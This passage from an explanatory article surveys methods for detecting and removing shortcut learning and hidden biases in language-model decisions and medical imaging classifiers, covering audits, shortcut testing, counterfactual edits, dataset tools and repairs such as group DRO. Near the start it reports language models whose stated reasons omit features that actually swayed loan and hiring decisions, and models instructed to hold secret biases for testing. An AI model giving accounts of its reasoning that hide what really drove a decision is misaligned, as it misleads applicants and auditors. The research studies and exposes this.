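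These studies mostly looked for influences that the researchers had chosen in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They had one language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and suggest features that might affect a decision. For each feature, a language model then wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. The model under test decided on both versions. The size of the bias is the difference in acceptance rates:

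Δ = P(accept | more of the feature) − P(accept | less of the feature)

The researchers reported a feature if it made a statistically significant difference and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models. The table shows some of the unstated biases they found.

| Model favoured | Task | Models affected | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
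| Women | All three | All seven, in at least one task | 1.5 to 6.0 points |
| Ethnic minorities | All three | Six, in at least one task | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Applicants with better English | Loans | Three | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Applications in a formal tone | Loans | Two | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Spanish speakers | Hiring | One | 4.0 points |

An audit comparing outcomes by race and gender could have found the first two. It would probably have missed the preference for a formal tone, a 4.4-point effect, or 44 more approvals per 1,000 loan applications. Two applicants with the same finances could get different answers because one wrote more casually, and the model's stated reasons would usually be financial.

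Whether this correlation is incorrect depends on whether tone is relevant to a loan and whether formal writers are more likely to repay, which the study did not test. Arcuschin and colleagues stress that an unstated influence is not necessarily unfair. English proficiency is also a concern because it could be a proxy for national origin. Unlike the preferences for women and minorities, those for language and tone were not consistent across the three tasks.

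To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour or disfavour certain features. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. Its main weakness is that rewriting one feature can accidentally change another. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested features for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained.

A model that mentions race more openly may be no less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method still counts that background as a stated factor and excludes it from the search, so it can miss a feature that the model dismisses but still uses.

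The search also covers only what the first language model suggests. It suggested formal writing and Spanish, which a person might have thought of too. It would be much less likely to suggest that a lender's model penalizes applicants named Jamila.

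## Which tests can show that a model relies on an incorrect correlation?

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can usually test for it directly. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, and the search tools still need a list of candidates. In both cases, the test has to distinguish information that affects the model's predictions from information that the model only contains.

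### Encoding an attribute and using it

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer bases the prediction on those numbers. If another model can predict a patient's age from the representation, the network encodes age. Networks often encode age without being trained to. A network must encode age to use it as a shortcut, but it can also encode age without ever using it, because the last layer can ignore that part of the representation.

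Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, introduced a way to tell the difference. If a network's unfairness comes from using age, then making it encode more age information should make it less fair, and making it encode less should make it fairer. If the network doesn't use the information, changing the amount should have no consistent effect. The test works as follows:

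1. Train a network to detect a disease, and give it a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
2. Repeat the training with different settings for the second output. A positive setting pushes the network to encode more about age, and a negative one pushes it to encode less.
3. Freeze each network's representation and train a simple model to predict age from it. The smaller the average error in years, the more the network encodes age.
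4. Measure how much the accuracy of each network's diagnoses varies with age.
5. Discard networks that diagnose too poorly to be useful, and calculate the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness of the diagnoses.

Brown and colleagues tried 25 settings and trained five networks with each, making 125 networks for every test. To measure unfairness, they estimated how steeply the true positive rate and the false positive rate rise or fall with age, and averaged the two slopes, ignoring their signs. If the average is s, performance changes over Δa years by a factor of roughly:

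e^(s × Δa)

A value of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age. Zero means performance doesn't steadily rise or fall with age.

### Results for age, race and acne

The main experiment used chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Ordinary networks encoded some age information. A simple model could predict age from their representations with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.

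Patients with effusion were on average only 3.1 years older than those without. The researchers made a more biased version of the data by dropping many older patients without effusion and many younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version, in which the two groups had similar ages, and ran the whole test on each version.

| | Original data | More biased data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
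| Age gap between patients with and without effusion | 3.1 years | 11.2 years | Almost none |
| Average AUC for effusion | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Rank correlation between age error and unfairness | −0.224 | −0.668 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age indicates a shortcut. Networks with larger errors encode less about age, so the correlation means that networks that encode less about age tend to make fairer diagnoses. The test found a weak negative correlation in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and none in the balanced data, as one would expect if it works.

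The experiment also shows that measuring how well a network encodes age is not enough to tell how much its performance depends on age. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average difference in performance per decade of age was 1.6% for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

Overall accuracy would also have been misleading. It was slightly higher on the biased data because age predicted effusion better there, so using age helped. A developer choosing between these networks by AUC would have picked the unfair ones.

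In a second test, the researchers studied networks that detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection. The attribute was race, recorded as Black or white. The correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.469. It was positive because encoding was measured this time by how well a simple model could predict race. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so using race did not improve the diagnoses.

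In a skin model, by contrast, changing how much age information the model encoded had no significant effect on its fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075), even though the model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other conditions.

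That is only a little weaker than the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result is better read as a lack of clear evidence for a shortcut than as proof that there was none. Brown and colleagues suggest that such gaps may also arise because a condition looks different in some patients, or because those patients' labels or images are of lower quality. A developer who assumed that age was a shortcut might spend months removing it and leave the real cause in place.

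Age is a difficult attribute to test because it affects the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore count its influence on a model as shortcut learning only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means. The test shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how much harm it does. It requires enough patients at different ages to measure unfairness reliably. It also requires retraining the network many times, which a hospital that buys a finished product can't do.

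The procedure does not require a protected attribute. The developer of the pneumonia model could test for reliance on the metal marker in the same way, by comparing error rates between the two hospitals. But someone would first have to suspect the marker and record which one is in each image.

### Changing the input and watching the prediction

An easier test changes the input instead of the model. The developer could digitally replace each hospital's marker with the other's and run the model again. Every diagnosis would change if the model always relied on the marker, and none would change if it relied on the shadow on the lung.

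A model tested on edited images may react to the editing itself. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a control for this. The researchers trained classifiers on data with a planted bias in the angle of the X-ray, varying the strength of the bias, and then used an image generator to show how each test image would look from a different angle. The stronger the planted bias, the more often the new angle changed the diagnosis. Random alterations to the same images had about the same effect at every level of bias, so the increase came from the angle and not from a general sensitivity to edits. Measures of accuracy had not revealed that the classifiers relied on the angle.

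Such edits can also help predict how a model will perform at a new hospital. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared results on edited images with results on real images from other scanners and from patients of one sex. For scanners, the edited images always correctly indicated whether performance would rise or fall. For sex, they did so in 83% of the combinations of model and patient group. Simpler alterations, such as changing an image's sharpness, were less reliable.

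In tests that edit text, the main requirement is that the edit must not change the correct answer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) altered descriptions of patients by swapping or removing their gender, or by making their messages sound more uncertain or more expressive. It excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, because a model should respond differently if a patient with ovarian symptoms becomes a man. Language models gave 28,800 answers to three yes-or-no questions about treatment, and people gave 7,200. The human answers are a useful comparison because an anxious tone might sway a doctor too.

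*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar design for triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. It changes patients' gender and tone but keeps the answer options and the correct answers the same. If the edits preserve the medical facts, any consistent change in a model's recommendations must come from the edits.

Another simple test is to train a model on the suspected shortcut alone. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* used this test because its networks might have been recognising the machine that made a recording instead of signs of a heart attack. A separate model trained only on information about the machine, such as its location and software version, had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. These details evidently did little to predict heart attacks in the paper's data, so recognising the machine would not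 have helped a network.

The researchers also tested whether networks first trained to predict age and sex were better at detecting heart attacks only because they could recognise older men. They gave a simple model each patient's actual age and sex along with a network's prediction, and the earlier training still helped. For one network, the AUC was 0.814 without the earlier training and between 0.843 and 0.853 with it. The networks had therefore learned something useful beyond age and sex, although this doesn't prove that they ignored either.

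*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to show where in an image a shortcut is, which none of the previous tests does. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under test, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, and one trained for the original task on balanced data. The aim is to find areas that the first two networks emphasise in ways that the third doesn't explain. The test then groups images with similar patterns, because a shortcut may be in a corner of some images and spread across others.

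Some of these groups had much higher error rates than others, so an auditor with little time would know which images to inspect first. Achara and colleagues criticise earlier detection methods, including shortcut testing, for giving developers too little information to reduce a shortcut. However, their own method also needs a suspected attribute and labels for it.

### UNMASK: finding patterns in text

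UNMASK, a system that Ravuru and Srivastava built for text classifiers, itself proposes the incorrect correlations a model might rely on. In the main experiment, GPT-4o read small batches of sentence pairs from MNLI, without their labels, and suggested superficial patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, so a computer could count how often the pattern occurred.

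GPT-4o generated 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after the system repaired or discarded faulty code and merged near-duplicates. The system then kept patterns that were significantly associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. From these it selected the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and predictive accuracy.

So far, the system had only found correlations in the data. To find out whether a classifier relied on a pattern, a language model rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. UNMASK then measured the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

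Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

It counted the classifier as relying on the pattern if this probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern in the sentence pair | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Average change after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
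| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| One sentence has a word like "always" and the other a word like "never" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
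| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The last row is weak evidence that models do not use every strong correlation in their data, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it for that claim. The average drop of 7.4 points was about as large as the drops for some confirmed patterns, and the test had only 27 usable sentence pairs. They estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The three patterns that affected BERT but not RoBERTa are better evidence, because the same edits produced clear effects in BERT and small, uncertain ones in RoBERTa.

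UNMASK was also applied to classifiers that detect toxic online comments. It confirmed all ten patterns it selected. Six involved words for particular races, religions or sexual orientations. The system found these without demographic labels, but it didn't find words for men or women. Another pattern was frequent use of "you", which is unrelated to any protected attribute. Removing this pattern, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 40 percentage points.

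Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points in BERT. But insults often make a comment toxic, so it may be appropriate for a classifier to rely on them. UNMASK can show that a model relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is relevant to the task.

In film reviews, the system found many words associated with positive or negative labels, such as "excellent" and "terrible". When it replaced them without changing the review's overall opinion, the predictions barely changed. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to recognise, and the rest of the review usually expresses it too.

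One run for the sentence-pair task cost about $9.54 in language model fees. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits to the sentence pairs and comments, and judged that 94 kept the correct label. The system needs labelled text and access to the classifier's probabilities. It can't find patterns that are hard to express in a line of code, such as a writing style or a topic. When several patterns occur in the same text, it usually removes them all at once, so the measured effect of each may be too large.

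### ShortKit-ML: comparing many detectors

Cajas and colleagues took a different approach with ShortKit-ML, a free software package that combines more than 20 existing detection methods. It examines a model's representations, which makes it usable even when the developer keeps the rest of the model secret. It looks for:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

This is Mehta's measure of dependence on an attribute, applied to the representation E instead of the prediction Ŷ. A positive result therefore shows that E encodes the attribute, but not that the model uses it.

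Each method gives a yes or no result, and the overall risk score is the share of yes results. To check the methods, Cajas and colleagues created artificial representations in which two groups differed by a known amount or not at all. Three of the 12 methods they could test in this way flagged a difference every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false alarms, but only five flagged a small real difference, so this rule would miss differences that small.

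The researchers then examined representations of chest X-rays from two collections, using seven networks for CheXpert and four for MIMIC-CXR. The table shows how many methods detected each attribute, with and without the three methods that always report a detection.

| Attribute | CheXpert, all 13 methods | CheXpert, 10 methods | MIMIC-CXR, all 13 methods | MIMIC-CXR, 10 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
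| Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Age | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |
| Race | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |

For a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and make-up are known to correlate with gender, the results of seven of the ten methods agreed. The X-ray evidence is clearly weaker.

It is weakest for race. Probes, simple models used to predict an attribute from the representation, detected sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues think networks encode race in a more scattered way that probes miss, so an audit that used only probes could wrongly declare a model safe. They may be right, but some of the other methods' detections may be false alarms. A fourth method also raised an alarm every time on long artificial representations, and it was among those that flagged the X-rays most often. Within each network, exactly the same methods detected age and race. The researchers attribute this to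 yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences.

The package needs a label for every attribute it checks. In MIMIC-CXR, the researchers had to combine Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into a single "non-White" group, which could hide patterns that affect only one of them. The package is best used to choose which attributes to test directly for reliance.

### G-AUDIT: checking the data before training

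A third tool, G-AUDIT, examines the data before anyone trains a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it, as The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. G-AUDIT builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images that its developers checked against hundreds of trained models. That version reliably identified planted signals that were almost invisible.

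The idea is that an attribute can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can recognise it in the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately. The first, utility, is the amount by which knowing attribute A reduces uncertainty about label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose half of the 1,000 pneumonia patients are ill and the marker is right for 95% of both the ill and the healthy. The marker reduces the uncertainty about a patient from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, so its utility is about 0.71 bits. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance, since an attribute with many categories can appear informative by accident.

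The second property is detectability. The tool trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and measures how much information its predictions give about the true attribute. If the disease affects how the image looks, the tool does this separately for sick and healthy patients. Otherwise, a network could predict the hospital by recognising pneumonia, without detecting the marker.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

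| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the image rather than the patient. Height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic produced a picture. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still detect the original ones. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility, so using it as a shortcut would not improve a model's predictions. The model could still work badly on dark skin for other reasons, such as a lack of examples.

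To estimate how much a shortcut could hurt performance, the researchers added an artificial signal that was as useful as the real attribute and very easy to detect. They trained a model on these data, then reversed the signal in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2 for the riskiest attributes. This drop is roughly an upper limit, because real attributes are harder to detect and their correlations seldom reverse completely.

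The tool also works on text and tables. In medical records labelled for doctors' use of stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Discrimination is still possible, because specialty can be a proxy for race or sex. All obstetrics patients were female, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

G-AUDIT needs to run only once for each combination of dataset and task, however many models developers later train. But it can't show whether those models use the attributes it flags. Experts also have to judge whether an attribute is a legitimate clue, as age often is in medicine.

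Drenkow and colleagues write that their method would automatically detect problems that earlier researchers found by hand, such as chest drains and watermarks, but this is true only if someone has recorded which images contain them. Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, gave The Jerusalem Post the example of a model that associates rulers with cancer because a specialist clinic uses them to measure tumours. The skin images came with no record of which ones contained a ruler, so the audit could at best have found an indirect sign of it, such as the clinic's usual image size.

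A lender would have a similar problem with Jamila. If first names generally have no effect on repayment, G-AUDIT would give them a utility close to zero, even though a model could learn something false about one name. With the settings its developers used, UNMASK ignores patterns that occur fewer than five times, and the lender has records of only three borrowers called Jamila. But once Jamila complains, anyone with access to the model can resubmit her application under a different name and see whether the score changes.

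## Can the bias be removed once it is known?

If changing Jamila's first name changes her credit score, the lender can easily repair the model by deleting first names from its records and retraining. It loses nothing useful if names have no effect on repayment. Repairing an image model is harder because the metal marker on an X-ray is part of the image, not a separate column in a table. A developer could black out the marker, but Pahde and colleagues point out that scanners also cause slight shifts in colour or brightness, which a mask cannot cover. Most repairs for image models therefore change how the network learns or how it uses what it has learned, and most require someone to record which images contain the shortcut.

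### Rebalancing the data

The most direct fix is to collect more cases that break the pattern, such as healthy patients from the hospital where most patients have pneumonia. If that is impossible, the developer can give the existing exceptions more weight in training.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) lists the sizes of the four subgroups in the Waterbirds training images, where the background usually matches the bird. In ordinary training, the large subgroups dominate the average. Rebalancing divides each image's weight by the size of its subgroup, which gives all four subgroups equal influence.

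| Subgroup | Images | Influence in ordinary training | Influence after rebalancing | Rule that follows the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 25% | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 25% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 25% | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 25% | right |
| Weighted accuracy of the background rule | | 95% | 50% | |
| Weighted accuracy of a rule that gets 90% of each subgroup right | | 90% | 90% | |

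In ordinary training, a model that classifies birds by their background scores better than one that looks at the birds and gets 90% right in every setting. Rebalancing makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. The background model then scores much worse, so training favours the rule based on the birds.

But the extra weight adds no new information, and a large network can still memorise 56 images. Rebalancing also makes waterbirds seem as common as landbirds, although only 23% of the images show waterbirds. A medical model trained on rebalanced data could overestimate the risk of a rare disease unless the developer adjusted its scores afterwards.

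### Finding the exceptions without labels

Rebalancing normally requires a label for the background of every image. Kumar's method is meant to identify the exceptions without these labels. It takes an ordinary network trained until it fits nearly all of its training images, then blurs each image and checks whether the prediction changes. Kumar reasons that the network has learned one broad rule for the images that fit the pattern but has memorised the exceptions one by one, so blurring is more likely to change its predictions for the exceptions.

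Blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the exceptions, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Because exceptions are rare, only 169 of the 462 images the method flagged were real exceptions. Kumar then rebalanced the data by type of bird and by whether the prediction had changed, and trained a new network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true subgroup labels.

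The method therefore achieved most of the benefit of labels, but Kumar tested it on only one dataset, with one training run per condition. The starting point of 57.3% is also well below the 72.6% that Bayat and colleagues reported for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. The blur left the broad colours of the background intact, but it might erase a small shortcut such as a hospital's marker, and the method could then flag the wrong patients.

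### Group DRO

Rebalancing gives every subgroup the same influence, even if the model already does well on some of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, concentrates on whichever subgroup has the highest average loss. Its objective is:

min over h of max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the model, g is a subgroup, n_g is the number of cases in it, and the sum covers only those cases. In the X-ray example, group DRO would select the rule based on the shadow over the one based on the marker.

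Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender explain how this works in practice in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, an April 2026 comparison of several repairs. The usual algorithm trains on all the subgroups together but keeps increasing the weight of those with high losses. The extra weight stops helping if the network memorises the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds, therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation and stopped training early. They also added C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the subgroup and C is a constant that the developer chooses. In Waterbirds, this addition is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

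Group DRO requires subgroup labels for all the training images and for the validation images, which the developer sets aside to choose between versions of the model.

### Changing a trained network

Some repairs start from a network that already relies on the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer can work because the earlier layers often contain the genuine cue, as Vasudeva and colleagues found with digits and vehicles. The standard version, deep feature reweighting, uses a set with the same number of cases from each subgroup. It is fast and needs labels only for that set. But the smallest subgroup limits the size of the set, so if one of four subgroups has only eight images, the set has 32.

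Another approach adds a penalty when predictions depend on the shortcut. In Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, the goal of training is roughly to minimise:

average loss + λ × dependence(Ŷ, B | Y)

B records the shortcut, such as which hospital took the X-ray, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula measures dependence among patients with the same true label. The model can still predict more pneumonia at the hospital that has more of it, but it is penalized for giving patients with the same diagnosis different predictions at different hospitals. A model that predicted everyone was healthy would also avoid the penalty, so the formula still needs the ordinary loss.

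This method needs a record of the shortcut and at least a few cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every pneumonia patient in the data came from one hospital and every healthy patient from the other, the penalty could not separate the illness from the hospital.

Developers can also edit the network's representation of each image. They first compare images of the same class with and without an artefact, such as a timestamp. This gives a direction v, the typical change in the representation when the artefact is present. A method called P-ClArC then replaces each representation a with:

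a_new = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here v has length 1, and z is the average representation of images without the artefact. Suppose the representation has two numbers, the artefact affects only the first, and the first number averages 1 in clean images. The edit then turns (3, 5) into (1, 5). A related method, RR-ClArC, does not edit the representation. It retrains the network with a penalty on how much the output changes when the representation moves along v.

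Pahde and colleagues tested these methods by planting artefacts in medical images. They added a black circle to images of melanomas, a timestamp to images of diseased guts and extra brightness to X-rays of enlarged hearts. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when the artefact appeared in images of every class.

| Repair | Skin | Gut | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
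| Penalise reactions to the direction | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| Remove the direction from every image | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Remove it only where the artefact seems present | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

Removing the direction from every image cut accuracy on clean gut images from 97% to 83%. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage", which happens when a direction also carries information about the disease. Editing only the images that seemed to contain the artefact avoided the loss. The penalty did best overall, but it requires further training. The researchers knew which images contained artefacts because they had planted them, but a hospital usually would not know.

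### When exceptions are very scarce

Delzer and Bender tested the repairs under harder conditions. They ran nine tests on five image datasets, using two versions of four of them. Each of those eight versions had only 1,000 images for training and validation. One version in each pair had subgroups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, and the other had subgroups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. They set aside a fifth of the images for validation, so each rare subgroup had eight training images and two validation images.

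They tested four of the repairs above and also counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates new exceptions. CFKD alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges the altered image. If the network's answer has changed to "tumour" but the teacher still judges the tissue to be healthy, the network has reacted to something irrelevant. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training data with the label "healthy".

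In the table below, the first two columns of figures show averages across all nine tests. The other columns show results from two versions of a tumour test in which the hospital's staining colour was the shortcut. All the methods except CFKD had the true subgroup labels.

| Repair | Average subgroup accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group, tumours (two rare subgroups) | Worst group, tumours (one rare subgroup) |
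|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | 9.2% | 42.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 23.0% | 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 53.9% | 75.6% |
| Direction removal (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Direction penalty (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% | 68.7% | 54.9% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 45.9% | 36.2% |

All five repairs helped on average, but none came close to solving the problem in every test. CFKD had the best average subgroup accuracy in six of the nine tests. In one of the tumour tests, however, it slightly lowered accuracy for the worst-off subgroup, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

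The ranking probably overstates CFKD's advantage. Both researchers had worked on the method before, and their teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other repairs did not have. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the original training, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. The network had usually memorised those images, so there was little left to correct. In a test with ovarian follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images from each subgroup instead of eight, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any repair.

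Having only two validation images from a subgroup also makes it hard to choose the best version of a repair. Developers normally train many versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on the validation images. With two images, the subgroup's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A version that is right in about half of such cases will get both images right a quarter of the time, so about five of 20 such versions would look perfect. A version that is right in 90% of cases has a 19% chance of getting at least one image wrong.

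This affected the results. In one test, the developers' software had to infer the subgroup labels, and the version of RR-ClArC with the best validation score averaged 57.0% accuracy across subgroups on the test images. Another of the top 20 versions would have come close to the 68.7% that the method achieved with true labels, but the developers could not have identified it from the validation images. Methods with fewer settings, such as group DRO, suffered less because there were fewer versions to compare, so the best validation score was less likely to be due to chance.

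Inferring the labels was unreliable. The researchers used a tool that groups images with similar heatmaps. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but produced no usable labels in four of the nine tests. In another test, it assigned 30 images to a subgroup that had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

### Levelling down

Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of the men and 80% of the women who have it. Lowering the rate for men to 80% would close the gap, but the model would then miss ten more of every 100 sick men and find no more sick women. Critics call this "levelling down". *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that methods for equalising results between groups often work this way, and sometimes make results worse for everyone.

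One reply is to aim for the highest possible accuracy in the worst-off subgroup rather than equality. Group DRO pursues this goal directly. Kumar's rebalancing also helped the worst-off, raising accuracy by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land while lowering it by only 1.9 points for landbirds on land. However, landbirds on land are far more common. Among 4,795 new images with the same mix as the training data, the rebalancing would cause about 66 extra errors for landbirds on land and prevent about 19 errors for the two rare subgroups. The worst-off benefit, so this isn't levelling down, but someone still has to decide whether their benefit justifies the extra errors.

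### When removing an attribute can work

Jones and colleagues ask when it can help to stop a network from encoding an attribute such as age or sex. Methods that do this, which they call fair representation learning, often train the network against a second model that is trained to predict the attribute from the network's representation.

Their argument divides the information in an image into X_Z, which depends on the disease, and X_A, which depends on the attribute. They call data unbiased if X_A adds nothing once X_Z is known:

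P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

The proof then has three steps:

1. If the equation holds in the training data, an ordinary model has no reason to encode the attribute, so there is nothing to remove.
2. If the equation fails in the test data, the attribute helps to predict the label there, so removing it discards useful information.
3. Removal can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the equation fails in training and holds in testing, which is impossible if the two sets of data follow the same pattern.

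In the X-ray example, switching from the marker to the shadow at the original two hospitals would correct 40 of every 1,000 diagnoses but make 190 others wrong. At a third hospital, where the marker is unrelated to illness, the same switch would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. A developer who tested the switch only at the original hospitals would conclude that it had failed.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't apply to coincidences in small samples. Deleting first names could help the next applicant named Jamila even if the lender's future applicants are just like its past ones.

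Jones and colleagues also trained 660 models on medical images. When training and test data followed the same pattern, removing the attribute never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then added biases to the training data and tested the models on unbiased data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when the bias came from corrupted images and the attribute was easy to detect. It helped little when the bias came from wrong labels or from different rates of disease, as in the X-ray example.

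Removal did the most damage when the attribute was hard to detect, perhaps because the network encoded it with the same features as the disease. These results cover only one kind of repair, so collecting more exceptions or using group DRO may still work. A proper test of the repair also needs unbiased data, but a developer with enough of it could train on it instead.

### Fairness at another hospital

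Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether repairs that work at one hospital also work elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training, group DRO, removal of demographic information and other methods. The share of enlarged hearts that ordinarily trained models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Group DRO and removing demographic information could close this gap with little effect on overall performance.

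The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that performed better in Boston generally performed better elsewhere too, but fairness was much less consistent. For fluid around the lungs, gaps by age in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, gaps by sex and race in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had only weak positive ones.

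Moving a model between hospitals can also create a gap between groups. One model trained on a California collection misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

Yang and colleagues found that, among models with adequate overall performance, those that encoded the least demographic information tended to have smaller gaps at other hospitals than those with the smallest gap in Boston. Across 42 comparisons, methods that removed demographic information also did best on average. This is compatible with the proof by Jones and colleagues, because the new hospitals' data did not follow the Boston pattern. But shortcut testing has shown that a network can encode an attribute without using it, so low encoding is only a rough guide for choosing a model.

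For models that identify healthy X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates also came with larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a score matches the true chance that a patient is healthy. The same score could then give a doctor an accurate estimate for one group and an overly optimistic one for another.

Later work suggests that larger models still have the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found larger fairness gaps in a general-purpose chest X-ray model than among radiologists, with more missed diagnoses for women, younger patients and Black patients. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which concerns lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, warns that accuracy and fairness tend to get worse when the local population differs from the one in the training data. Developing models locally would reduce that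 difference, but a small local dataset may contain very few exceptions to an incorrect correlation. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's performance in each group after they start using it.

### Attributes that matter medically

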